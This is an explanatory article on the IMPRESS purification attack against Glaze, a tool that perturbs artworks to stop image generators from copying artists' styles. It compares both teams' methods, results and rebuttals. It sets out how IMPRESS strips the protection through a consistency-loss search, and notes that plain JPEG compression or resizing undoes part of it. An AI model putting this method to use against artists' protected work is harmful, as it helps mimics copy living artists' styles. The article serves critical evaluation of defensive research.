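# The IMPRESS purification attack on Glaze and the Glaze team's response

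## How Glaze protects an artwork

Glaze is a free program that makes small, calculated changes to digital artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago released it in March 2023, and by June artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. Later that year, *IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang et al., 2023) described a method for cancelling the changes and reported that it restored most of the style copying that Glaze had blocked. The Glaze team replied that the method worked poorly on living artists' work and that the paper had used a faulty measure to evaluate it. Both arguments assume some knowledge of how image generators store pictures and learn from them.

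### Image generators and style mimicry

Stable Diffusion, the generator at the centre of the dispute, is a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design to reduce computation. Most of the data in a digital picture records detail that nobody notices, but earlier diffusion models processed every pixel and could take hundreds of days of GPU time to train.

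Developers train such a model in two stages. First comes the autoencoder. Its encoder E shrinks a picture x to a code z = E(x), a grid of numbers several times smaller than the picture along each side; at a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Its decoder D turns the code back into a picture, D(E(x)), which should look like the one that went in. Then comes the denoiser, a network that learns only from codes. The training program adds random noise ε to the code of a captioned picture, and the denoiser has to predict that noise. Training makes the following error as small as possible on average:

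$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2$$

Here z_t is the code after t steps of added noise, τ(y) is the caption y in numerical form, and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes it step by step, guided by the user's text, and passes the finished code through the decoder. The denoiser works only with codes, so anything it learns about a painter's style comes from them.

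Style mimicry means making a generator produce new images in a particular artist's style. Typing the artist's name can be enough for Van Gogh, because the generator's original training data contain his paintings. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that a name is not enough for styles the training data barely represent, which often belong to the most vulnerable artists. Researchers in the dispute therefore distinguish historical artists, whose styles the generator has already learned well, from living contemporary artists, whose styles it has barely learned.

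To copy a contemporary artist, a mimic fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of images. The mimic collects the artist's works, has a captioning program describe each one, and adds the artist's name to every caption ("mountain range by [artist]"). Training ties the name to whatever the pictures have in common, so the mimic can then ask for any subject "by" that artist. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that fine-tuning could tie a rare word to a particular dog or vase with three to five photographs and about five minutes on one graphics processor. In its own tests of mimicry, the Glaze team used roughly two dozen works per artist. On the Glaze website, the team reports that working artists have lost commissions and that poor imitations circulate with the artists' names still in the files.

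### From artwork to Glazed image

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) aims to spoil the images that a mimic trains on. If the denoiser learns from codes, a change that people hardly notice will teach it something false when that change moves a picture's code a long way. Tools for hiding faces from recognition software already worked on this principle, and the team tried adapting some of them. Artists judged the protection from the best of these, Fawkes, successful in only 41.0% of their ratings when the visible change was held to the same level as in Glaze. The team's explanation was that an image generator's code has to retain objects, places and colours as well as style, and the older tools altered all of these at once, which wasted part of the change on features other than style.

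Targeting only an artwork's style is difficult because nobody has defined style mathematically. Glaze therefore uses style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture in another style while leaving its subject and layout mostly unchanged.

Glaze first chooses a target style T. It measures how far the artist's works are, in the generator's feature space, from each of 1,119 candidate styles drawn from the WikiArt collection. It then picks one at random from the candidates between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A target too close to the original would be useless because an untrained viewer might not notice that a model had switched styles, for example from Impressionism to Fauvism.

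Next, Glaze uses a style-transfer model Ω to make a copy of the artwork x in the target style T, written Ω(x,T). The 2023 experiments also used Stable Diffusion for this step. For example, a charcoal portrait might be redone as an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh. Because the original and the copy share their content, the difference between their codes mostly reflects style.

The last step is a search for the protective perturbation δ, the small change that Glaze will add to the artwork. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, write the problem this way:

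$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) < p$$

E(x+δ) is the code of the protected image, E(Ω(x,T)) is the code of the repainted copy, and the double bars give the distance between them. Glaze minimizes that distance, while the condition on the right caps the visible change at a budget p. In practice, the program adjusts δ over 500 small steps, adds a penalty whenever the change exceeds the budget, and outputs x+δ, the Glazed image. Processing one artwork took an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

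LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a computed score of how different two images look to people. Comparing pixel values directly is a poor measure of this because blurring, for instance, can greatly change how a picture looks while changing its pixel values only slightly. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgments of image patches and found that the internal activations of image-classification networks matched those judgments far better than older formulas did. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation. It feeds both images through such a network, weights their activations at several layers, takes the difference at each layer, averages it over the area of the image and adds up the layers. A low total means that the two pictures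 should look alike.

Suppose a mimic fine-tunes a model on Glazed charcoal portraits without trying to remove the protection, which is called naive mimicry. The captions still describe the pictures correctly, probably because the perturbation mostly leaves content alone, but the pictures' codes lie near those of oil paintings in the style of Van Gogh. Training links the artist's name to that style, or to a blend of it and the artist's own, so the model later produces that style or blend when asked for a picture by the artist.

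According to Shan, Cryan and colleagues, a partial shift can be enough because a generator's output varies continuously, so any displacement of the code shows up somewhere in the picture. Face recognition, by contrast, gives a discrete answer, which a weakened perturbation often leaves unchanged. A mimic also needs good pictures, and couldn't pass off a realist portrait with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes as the artist's work. Glaze's objective places no condition on how the protected image looks after passing through the encoder and decoder, and IMPRESS later exploited this gap.

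### The 2023 evaluation

The Glaze team recruited four contemporary artists for its tests, each of whom supplied 26 to 34 private works, and added 195 historical artists from WikiArt. It fine-tuned two public generators, Stable Diffusion and the weaker DALL·E-mega, on original and on Glazed works, and scored the resulting pictures in two ways.

The first score came from artists, who each saw four imitations beside four genuine works and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The score is the share who chose "successful" or "very successful". The second score came from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains that this training lets CLIP sort images into categories that a user names. The team gave it 40 genres. CLIP genre accuracy is the share of generated images that CLIP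 assigns to the copied artist's genre. The 2023 paper reported a reverse measure, "genre shift", which is the share of images for which the artist's genre was not among CLIP's top three. In both columns below, a higher figure means better protection.

| Generator | Artists | Artists' ratings, without and with Glaze | CLIP genre shift, without and with Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Contemporary | 4.6% → 94.3% | 2.4% → 96.4% |
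| Stable Diffusion | Historical | 4.2% → 93.3% | 1.3% → 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega | Contemporary | 31.9% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% → 96.8% | 5.8% → 97.1% |

The two scores agree closely wherever Glaze is used. They differ in the DALL·E-mega rows without Glaze, where artists judged that about 30% of imitations had failed, while the CLIP-based failure rate was about 6%. DALL·E-mega produces worse images, but CLIP can still classify a bad cubist painting as cubist. Shan, Cryan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called the CLIP score supplemental. The team had dropped it by October 2023.

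In 2023, Glaze's measured protection was only one percentage point lower for historical artists than for contemporary ones. This is harder to reconcile with the team's later warning, on the Glaze website, that the tool is "less or not effective" for styles a generator has already been trained on, such as Van Gogh's.

All these figures come from a budget of p = 0.05. In a separate survey of 1,156 artists, more than 92% said they would post work altered that much instead of the original. Nearly a third would have accepted p = 0.2, where the changes are obvious.

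The team also tried to defeat its own tool, on the assumption that the mimic knew exactly how it worked:

- Adding random noise to the Glazed works, or compressing them as JPEG files, left artists' ratings of the protection above 87.4%. Cleaning up the generated pictures afterwards with a denoising or upscaling program brought the figure down to no less than 85.3%.
- Retraining the encoder to give Glazed and original works the same code left it above 88.7%.
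- A detector trained on 20 genuine works by an artist missed nearly half of the Glazed images, and more than a third of its alarms were false.

The Glaze team reported that two attempts by outsiders to defeat the tool in the months after its release also failed, but it supported this with sample pictures and no ratings. One of the attempts used a filter that repeatedly smoothed the pixels. When only a quarter of an artist's works were Glazed, so that the mimic also had clean images, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time.

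The Glaze team obtained these results with its own fine-tuning procedure, and the artists' ratings are ambiguous because participants counted the protection as successful even when an imitation was merely ugly. Adding noise and retraining the encoder both damaged the generated pictures, so part of the resistance reported in 2023 reflects that damage. A countermeasure that weakened the perturbation while keeping the picture clean might have scored quite differently.

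### Why removal matters

An artist protects an image once, and whoever downloads it can try any later method on it. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) had described the same problem for photographs of faces. The perturbation has to work against every future model, while the person training the model can adapt to the tool or just wait for a better model. They showed that waiting worked against Fawkes, a tool for protecting such photographs that several members of the Glaze team had built. The version released in July 2020 was ineffective against a recognition model that appeared in March 2021. They concluded that there would be no arms race, because a better tool cannot protect pictures that have already been collected.

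Artists are somewhat better placed than people trying to protect photos of their faces, because styles change more than faces do. Over 81% of the artists the Glaze team surveyed said their style had changed during their career, and half of these worried less about theft of their older styles. Artists can also use newer protection on new work. But Hönig and colleagues note that Glazing a picture again and re-uploading it may achieve little, since the earlier version can survive in an internet archive. The Glaze team wrote in 2023 that it was under "no illusion" about Glaze lasting in the long run. It has kept the program's code closed to make tailored attacks harder.

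Purification, the processing of a protected image to cancel its perturbation, threatens every Glazed work already online. Cao and colleagues shared their code and discussed the attack with the Glaze team before posting their paper, *IMPRESS*, on 30 October 2023. The paper appeared as a poster at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference held in New Orleans from 10 to 16 December. The Glaze team posted its response on 12 December.

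## The IMPRESS method and its reported results

A latent diffusion model given a picture and no text prompt should return almost the same picture after encoding it, adding and removing noise, and decoding the result. Cao and colleagues passed a Monet painting through Stable Diffusion this way and got a close copy. A Glazed version of the painting came back visibly closer in style to Glaze's target, in this case Picasso's Cubism.

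The decoder works from the code alone, and Glaze had moved the painting's code close to that of a Cubist repainting, so the reconstruction does not match the picture. Anyone who downloads the picture can measure this mismatch without seeing the original. IMPRESS, short for "Imperceptible Perturbation Removal System", searches for a similar-looking picture that matches its own reconstruction.

### The two conditions and the objective

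Call the original artwork x, the protected image x_ptb and the purified image x_pur. The similarity condition is that x_pur should look like x. The mimic does not have x, but Glaze has kept x_ptb close to it, so the method requires x_pur to look like x_ptb instead. The consistency condition is that x_pur should come back almost unchanged from the model, as a clean image does. Together they give the objective:

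$$\min_{x_{pur}}\ \lVert x_{pur} - D(E(x_{pur})) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\text{LPIPS}(x_{pur},\, x_{ptb}) - \Delta_L,\ 0)$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is the squared pixel difference between the image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The second term, the similarity loss, uses LPIPS, the perceptual score that also limits Glaze's changes. This loss is zero while the purified image stays within an allowance Δ_L of the Glazed one, and it grows beyond that. The weight α sets how much the excess counts. Cao and colleagues preferred LPIPS to a cap on the change in each pixel because it allows larger changes in parts of a picture as long as the picture still looks the same to a person.

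The consistency condition covers the whole model, but the loss uses only the encoder and decoder. Minimizing the full version would require tracing each pixel's effect through every step of adding and removing noise, which Cao and colleagues judged too difficult. They argued that they could omit the diffusion steps because, without a prompt, those steps only reconstruct the code they started from. This simplification suits an attack on Glaze, which computes its perturbation against the encoder, not the denoiser.

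The search starts from the Glazed image plus a little random noise. At each step the program encodes and decodes the current image, computes the two losses, and adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces their sum. The generator stays fixed. For artworks, Cao and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with Δ_L = 0.1 and α = 0.1, which took an average of 141 seconds per image. Their version of Glaze took 90 seconds to add the protection.

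The allowance of 0.1 is twice the budget of 0.05 that Cao and colleagues gave Glaze, so IMPRESS can alter a picture more than Glaze did. They found that too large an allowance let the search destroy some of the style and content, while too small an allowance left part of the perturbation in place. They chose their settings using one artist's work, which they then left out of the test.

### Whether the search leads back to the original

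Neither term in the objective contains x. Shan and colleagues pointed this out in their response, writing that IMPRESS assumes the optimization will move the image back to the original's code.

The assumption is partly justified. A search could remove the mismatch in a Glazed Monet either by making the picture look Cubist, to agree with its code, or by changing the code until it decodes to the Monet that people see. The similarity loss discourages the first because it would change the picture conspicuously. But the original is only one of many pictures that could satisfy both conditions. A slightly blurred copy, for instance, might reconstruct well and still fall within the allowance.

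Cao and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring how far the purified image's code was from the clean original's code after each of the 3,000 steps. They used the clean image only for this measurement, and IMPRESS had no access to it. For every artist, the average distance across their pictures fell gradually. This is good evidence that the search moves in the right direction, since nothing in the objective forces it to. It is weaker evidence that the perturbation is gone, because the code can move closer to the original's without reaching it, and the Glaze team argues that even a partial displacement affects what a generator learns. The more direct test is to fine-tune a generator on purified works and look at its output.

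### The style-mimicry experiment

Glaze's code is closed, so Cao and colleagues wrote their own version from the April 2023 draft of the Glaze paper. All their results are for this re-implementation, not the program that artists download.

The IMPRESS researchers had no unpublished art to work with, so they used historical artists from WikiArt. They dropped every artist whose genuine works CLIP sorted into the right genre less than 80% of the time. From the rest, they took the nine with the most works, eight for the test and one for choosing the settings. This filter made CLIP more reliable for judging the results, but it also restricted the test to well-documented painters in styles CLIP recognizes easily.

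For each of the eight artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clean, Glazed or purified copies of 24 captioned works and evaluated 100 pictures. An imitation counted as a success if the artist's genre was among the classifier's top three out of 39 labels, which would happen about 8% of the time by random guessing. The criterion is generous because it accepts any of the top three labels and checks only genre, so any convincing Impressionist picture would count as a successful imitation of Monet.

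CLIP was one of two classifiers. The other came from Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, who showed that an image generator can label pictures without further training. The method adds noise to a picture's code and has the denoiser predict that noise once for each candidate caption, such as "Cubism" or "Impressionism". The caption that gives the smallest average error becomes the label:

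$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_i}, t_i, \tau(c)) \rVert_2^2$$

This is the same error that the generator was trained to reduce, averaged over N samples of noise and compared across captions. The error varies widely between noise samples, so Li and colleagues used the same samples for every caption. The difference in error between two captions, which is all the classifier uses, varied much less. The method has some value as a check on CLIP because it works differently, but it is not fully independent of what is being tested, since the imitations also came from a diffusion model. Like CLIP, it returns only a genre and ignores the quality of the picture.

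The table gives the average results Cao and colleagues reported. "Recovered" is the share of the accuracy lost to Glaze that each treatment restored, calculated from their figures.

| Images used for fine-tuning | CLIP genre accuracy | Recovered | Diffusion classifier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | – | 95.4% | – |
| Glazed | 42.5% | – | 42.9% | – |
| Glazed, then JPEG compression | 64.9% | 46% | 67.6% | 47% |
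| Glazed, then random noise | 47.9% | 11% | 40.9% | −4% |
| Glazed, then resizing | 66.6% | 50% | 68.0% | 48% |
| Glazed, then IMPRESS | 87.0% | 92% | 82.3% | 75% |

IMPRESS did best on both measures, although its measured success was noticeably lower with the diffusion classifier than with CLIP. The paper's main claim, that purified images come close to clean ones, fits the CLIP results better, because a 13-point gap remained with the diffusion classifier.

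More surprisingly, halving a picture's width and height and then enlarging it again undid about half of the measured protection, though this simple treatment takes no knowledge of Glaze. Heavy JPEG compression, another simple treatment, was nearly as effective. The Glaze team reported that Glaze held up better against compression, but they used artists' ratings, which also counted ugly imitations as successes for Glaze.

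IMPRESS's lead over JPEG compression may understate what compression can do. Cao and colleagues tested JPEG at only one quality setting, 15 out of 100, which is low enough to damage the picture itself. In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) had already criticized the Glaze team for testing only qualities between 10 and 20, and recommended milder settings between 65 and 95.

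Three other treatments did worse. CLIP genre accuracy was 51.3% with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and 46.5% after retraining the encoder to resist perturbations. Combining resizing, flipping and JPEG compression gave 52.9%, well below resizing or compression alone. Cao and colleagues did not explain that last result, and it is a reason not to read too much into the exact ranking of the simple methods.

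They also uploaded clean, Glazed and purified works by four of the artists to Scenario, a commercial service that trains a generator on a customer's images. The Glaze team had used the same service in its own evaluation. Imitations based on purified works resembled those based on clean ones, while those based on Glazed works had the wrong style and sometimes unrecognizable content. The setting was realistic, but Cao and colleagues supported this result only with sample pictures and gave no scores.

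### Differences between artists

The results differ greatly among the eight painters, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the accuracy for clean, Glazed and purified training images, in that order.

| Artist | CLIP genre accuracy (%) | Diffusion classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camille Pissarro | 80 → 2 → 88 | 100 → 5 → 61 |
| Paul Cézanne | 93 → 6 → 73 | 100 → 31 → 98 |
| Claude Monet | 93 → 20 → 95 | 100 → 16 → 91 |
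| Pyotr Konchalovsky | 76 → 34 → 68 | 90 → 41 → 90 |
| Childe Hassam | 99 → 53 → 95 | 98 → 47 → 65 |
| Eugène Boudin | 98 → 70 → 95 | 93 → 34 → 80 |
| Raphael Kirchner | 88 → 77 → 91 | 93 → 87 → 93 |
| Albrecht Dürer | 99 → 78 → 91 | 89 → 82 → 81 |

The re-implemented Glaze hardly protected Dürer or Kirchner. Imitations of their work mostly passed both classifiers without purification, so they are a poor test of IMPRESS. Glaze did strongly protect Pissarro, Cézanne and Monet, and IMPRESS was effective against that protection. CLIP genre accuracy for Pissarro rose from 2% to 88%, higher than the 80% for his clean works, and most of the lost accuracy also returned for Cézanne and Monet.

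The measured effectiveness of IMPRESS depends on the classifier. For Pissarro, recovery was complete when measured with CLIP, but the diffusion classifier placed only 61% of the imitations in the right genre. Hassam's results show a similar gap of 30 points. For Cézanne, the diffusion classifier gave the higher figure, 98% compared with 73% for CLIP. With only eight artists and gaps this large, the averages of 87.0% and 82.3% are rough estimates.

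### The choice of target style

Cao and colleagues used a single target style, "Cubism by Picasso", for all eight painters, whereas Glaze picks targets at random. They wanted a test that others could repeat. They took the target from the examples in the Glaze paper and found that it protected better than any other single target they tried.

The Cubist target favoured Glaze. When they imitated the random selection as closely as they could, CLIP genre accuracy on Glazed works was 59.8% instead of 42.5%. Purification then raised it to 87.9%, almost the same as with the Cubist target. The choice of target therefore affected the strength of the protection but had little effect on the attack's result. For a given artist, a well-chosen target could push accuracy on Glazed works below 10%.

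Even the stronger of the two figures falls well short of what the Glaze team had reported. *Glaze* reported a 96.0% genre shift for historical artists, which corresponds to a CLIP genre accuracy of about 4%, compared with 42.5% for the re-implementation. Cao and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of targets, and noted that the Glaze paper did not specify its style data and settings fully enough to reproduce.

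The length of fine-tuning may also have contributed. The Glaze team trained for 3,000 steps and Cao and colleagues for 500. Stable Diffusion already associates Monet's name with his style, and 500 steps of training on Glazed works might not overwrite that association. It could also have helped the models trained on purified works. None of the reported comparisons used Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the 87.0% it could reach from the artist's name alone.

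A mimic attacking the real Glaze might therefore face a stronger perturbation than the average one in this experiment. The results for Pissarro and Cézanne are the best available evidence on that case, because their Glazed accuracies of 2% and 6% match Glaze's published strength. As measured by CLIP, IMPRESS restored all of the lost accuracy for Pissarro and about 77% of it for Cézanne. These results make it unlikely that the attack succeeded only because the re-implementation was poor, but two artists are a narrow basis for a general claim.

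### The image-editing test

Cao and colleagues presented IMPRESS as a general tool for evaluating protective perturbations, and they also tried it on PhotoGuard. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which alters a photograph so that a generator asked to edit it produces something unrealistic. The simpler version moves the photograph's code towards that of a plain grey image. Cao and colleagues attacked a stronger, slower version that computes the perturbation through the diffusion steps as well.

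The researchers protected 80 portraits and had Stable Diffusion replace the backgrounds with the prompt "A person in an airplane". They then compared each result with the same edit of the unprotected photograph, using three standard measures of image similarity on which higher is better. On SSIM, which compares local structure, protected photographs scored 0.41, IMPRESS raised this to 0.49, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.52. On PSNR, which is based on pixel error, protected photographs scored 14.24, IMPRESS raised this to 15.61, and JPEG raised it to 15.51. On VIF-p, IMPRESS scored 0.16 and JPEG 0.15. The differences between IMPRESS and JPEG are small compared with the variation that the paper reports for each score, so the elaborate search IMPRESS uses did about as well as ordinary JPEG compression.

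Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had found the same weakness in April 2023. In their examples, compressing the photograph at a quality of 75 to 85 restored stable edits even against the stronger version of PhotoGuard, but blurring, rotating or flipping it did not help. IMPRESS therefore clearly outperforms simple treatments only in the style experiment.

IMPRESS fares less well as a practical tool in later work on editing. *BlurGuard* (2025) tested seven purification methods, including IMPRESS, and found that they readily defeated existing protections but not the one it proposed. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that IMPRESS consistently degraded the images, leaving them further from the clean photographs than the protected versions were, by a standard measure of image quality. The paper attributed this partly to errors that build up as the image passes repeatedly through the encoder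 and decoder. In its tests, IMPRESS also took about 12 minutes per image, compared with one minute for the paper's own method.

### An attempt to harden Glaze

If IMPRESS works by reducing the mismatch between an image and its reconstruction, a version of Glaze that avoids creating this mismatch might resist it. Cao and colleagues tested this defence by adding their consistency loss to Glaze's objective, with a weight β to control its influence. The modified program searched for a perturbation that moved the image's code towards the target style while keeping the image close to its reconstruction.

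| Weight β | 1 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP genre accuracy, hardened Glaze | 42.5% | 41.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 77.1% |
| After IMPRESS | 85.6% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 85.7% | 82.1% |

At the best setting, β = 40, IMPRESS still brought accuracy back to 81.9%, about five points less than against ordinary Glaze. The diffusion classifier showed no benefit from the hardened version, with purified works scoring 84.0% with it and 82.3% without it. At β = 1,000, the images reconstructed so well that the protection largely disappeared. A more sophisticated optimizer, designed to balance competing goals, did no better, and a similar change to PhotoGuard also failed.

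Cao and colleagues suspected that three goals were hard to optimize together, and that two of them conflicted. The second explanation is persuasive because Glaze has to make a Monet's code resemble that of a Cubist picture, while consistency requires the same code to decode to a Monet. Both are possible only if the decoder turns a code near the Cubist one into something that looks like the original, and a small perturbation can produce few such codes. The experiment tested only this one way of hardening Glaze, with the same re-implementation and genre classifiers as before, but it suggests that the mismatch is difficult to remove without also removing much of the protection.

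## The Glaze team's response

Shawn Shan, Stanley Wu, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao wrote the Glaze team's four-page reply. They used the IMPRESS researchers' code to test the attack on artists they chose themselves. They concluded that IMPRESS had limited effect for living artists, did badly on smoothly painted pictures and blurred even images that Glaze had never altered. They also argued that CLIP genre accuracy was the wrong way to judge IMPRESS.

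### How the two tests differed

| | Cao and colleagues | Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze's budget for visible change | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Script released with the model, 500 steps | DreamBooth, 600 to 1,000 steps |
| Artists | Eight historical | Two contemporary, two historical |
| Evidence | Genre classifiers, 100 pictures per artist | Example pictures, judged by eye |

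The larger budget lets Glaze move a picture's code further, so the Glaze team tested IMPRESS against a stronger perturbation. Shan and colleagues call 0.07 the default "as described in the paper", but the results in *Glaze* used a budget of 0.05. They kept the purification settings from the IMPRESS paper, which its researchers had tuned against the weaker perturbation. A mimic could retune them, but would have to guess how strongly an artist had Glazed the work, and allowing purification to change the picture more would risk more damage to it.

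The Glaze team changed the generator, the fine-tuning method and the artists as well as the budget. If IMPRESS did worse in the team's tests, any of these changes could be the reason, and the response includes no test that varies only one of them.

### Living artists

Glaze is mainly for living artists, but the IMPRESS researchers had not tested any living artist's work. Shan and colleagues used works by Kim van Deun and Karla Ortiz, a fine artist whose *Musa Victoriosa* was the first painting publicly released with Glaze's protection. For each artist, they fine-tuned one model on original works and another on works they had Glazed and then purified. They showed pictures from both models side by side and pointed to a "significant amount of artifacts" (visible flaws) in those from the model trained on purified works.

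The IMPRESS objective does not depend on how well the generator can already imitate the painter, so this can matter only afterwards, during fine-tuning. A generator that already links Monet's name to his style needs little information from the purified pictures, as long as they no longer distort what it learns. It must learn nearly all of Ortiz's style from the pictures, so any leftover perturbation or damage from purification can appear in the imitations. This makes the objection plausible, although the response does not explain this mechanism.

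In the IMPRESS results, fine-tuning on Glazed works cut CLIP genre accuracy for Pissarro to 2%, so that training overrode whatever the generator had already learned about his style. Purification brought the figure back to 88%, so it must have removed much of what had disrupted the training. But recovering a style the generator had already learned is easier than learning a new one from two dozen pictures. Only a test on contemporary artists can show whether purified works are good enough to teach it a new style.

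The response's pictures are weak evidence on this point because they include imitations made from original works and from purified works, but none made from Glazed works that were not purified. The reader therefore cannot tell whether purification turned useless imitations of Ortiz into slightly flawed ones or changed nothing.

The pictures also do not show whether the flaws came from Glaze's perturbation surviving purification or from IMPRESS itself. Fine-tuning a model on original works that had gone through IMPRESS but had never been Glazed would have distinguished these causes. Cao and colleagues ran all four combinations (with and without Glaze, with and without purification) for their historical painters, but they scored only genre.

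Shan and colleagues also gave no success rates and did not explain how they picked the examples. Other researchers could not easily repeat the test because Glaze's code is closed. Hönig and colleagues later asked the Glaze team for a version with adjustable settings, but the team refused. Hönig's group therefore had to use the public program, which offers only "Default", "Medium" and "High", for their user study of protection for contemporary artists.

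### Smooth surfaces

In their other test, Shan and colleagues used two nineteenth-century Russian painters, Ivan Aivazovsky, known for Romantic seascapes, and Ivan Shishkin, a realist painter of forests. The generator had already learned both styles, yet the imitations made from purified works again showed many artifacts. They attributed this to the search needing to be very precise to recover a smooth surface. Stray marks are much easier to see in a clear sky than among Monet's brushstrokes.

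The IMPRESS results don't settle this. Most of the eight artists tested, including Monet, Pissarro and Hassam, used visible, broken brushwork. Kirchner, an illustrator, comes closest to a smooth style, but the re-implemented Glaze barely protected his work, so his high score after purification is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness.

The Glaze website warns that the program's changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so some of the artifacts in the Aivazovsky and Shishkin imitations could be traces of Glaze that IMPRESS failed to remove. These would still protect the artist, since a mimic wants clean pictures. But when judging IMPRESS, it matters whether the artifacts are leftover traces or damage from purification, because a mimic could try to remove the traces with another tool but could not recover texture that purification had destroyed.

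The two Russian painters also complicate the argument about living artists, because if IMPRESS leaves artifacts in styles the generator knows well, unfamiliarity cannot be the only cause of the artifacts in the Ortiz and van Deun imitations. Shan and colleagues tried to rule out style as the explanation for Ortiz by noting that her work resembles that of some historical artists in the IMPRESS paper, but they did not name those artists. It is hard to separate the effects of familiarity and surface with two contemporary artists, two historical artists and no scores.

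### Damage to clean images

A mimic who cannot tell which pictures an artist has Glazed might run all of them through IMPRESS, so its effect on clean pictures matters. The two papers appear to contradict each other on this. Shan and colleagues compared original artworks with their purified versions and found the purified ones "much more blurry", with texture missing. Cao and colleagues had also applied IMPRESS to clean artworks and concluded that it "does not affect clean data".

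The IMPRESS researchers based their conclusion on genre scores. They purified clean works, fine-tuned a generator on them and classified what it produced:

| Images used for fine-tuning | CLIP genre accuracy | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Clean, then IMPRESS | 91.2% | 92.5% |

The Glaze team looked at the purified images, whereas the IMPRESS team looked at the genre of the images a model produced after training on them. Both findings can be true, because a softened Impressionist landscape is still an Impressionist landscape, and so are the imitations from a model trained on it. The scores show that purifying clean works does little harm to a model's ability to reproduce genre, but they don't rule out other kinds of harm.

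The method can also be expected to cause some blur. The autoencoder tends to lose fine texture, so removing texture can bring a picture closer to its own reconstruction.

Another result in the IMPRESS paper supports the Glaze team. In the photo-editing experiment, Cao and colleagues also purified unprotected photographs. Edits of these had an average SSIM of 0.59 when compared with the same edits of the untouched photographs, where identical pictures would score 1. They found this reassuring because it was well above the 0.49 for photographs that PhotoGuard had protected and IMPRESS had purified. Still, purification noticeably changed the edits of clean photographs, although small changes to an input can have large effects on a generator's output.

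The response also overstates its evidence here. Its abstract refers to collateral damage to "mimicry result for clean images", but the body shows only the purified artworks, not imitations made from them. The IMPRESS researchers did examine such imitations, and the samples they printed look much like imitations made from untouched works. Neither team used a measure finer than a genre label to test how far the blur carries over into mimicry.

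### The case against CLIP genre accuracy

Shan and colleagues also objected that CLIP does not measure quality and still classifies a bad cubist painting as cubist, a weakness the team had acknowledged in its original paper. They argued that this matters most for attacks on Glaze, because these tend to damage the artwork while removing the protection. They wrote that their tests in late September 2023 had shown CLIP to be a poor indicator of successful mimicry, and that they stopped using it with version 1.1 of Glaze in October. They published no figures from those tests.

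Cao and colleagues adopted the measure from the Glaze team's paper, *Glaze*, where it supplemented artists' ratings. Using it was a reasonable way to make their results comparable, but they left out the ratings and so had no measure of whether an imitation was good.

CLIP overlooks poor quality in imitations based on both Glazed and purified works, so the objection alone cannot explain the rise in accuracy from 42.5% to 87.0%. Damage to the training images does not seem to explain it either, since filtering out fine detail or adding noise had raised accuracy only slightly. Purification had restored something of the style. But the score cannot establish whether the imitations were good enough to pass as the artist's work, which is what a mimic needs and what the IMPRESS researchers imply when they describe the mimicry as successful.

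Shan and colleagues do not discuss the diffusion classifier, on which purified works scored 82.3%. That result makes it less likely that the recovery was specific to CLIP, although this classifier does not measure quality either.

The Glaze team had no better automatic measure. It also rejected the Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, citing evidence that it misjudges image generators. Human judges are the standard alternative, but Shan and colleagues called them expensive and inconsistent. They wrote that crowd workers often lack the expertise to judge mimicry and that professional artists can cost too much. The team had nevertheless collected artists' ratings for its original paper. Even a small blind comparison by artists would have been stronger evidence than pictures selected and judged by one side of the dispute.

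### Section 1201 of US copyright law

The response ends by suggesting that removing Glaze's perturbation might be illegal circumvention under Section 1201 of US copyright law. Congress added this section in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and it forbids people to break certain digital locks. Shan and colleagues argued that an artist who Glazes a picture is probably both stating an explicit "opt-out" from training and applying a measure to control access to the work. They presented this as an open question, and their only legal source was an article on a law firm's website.

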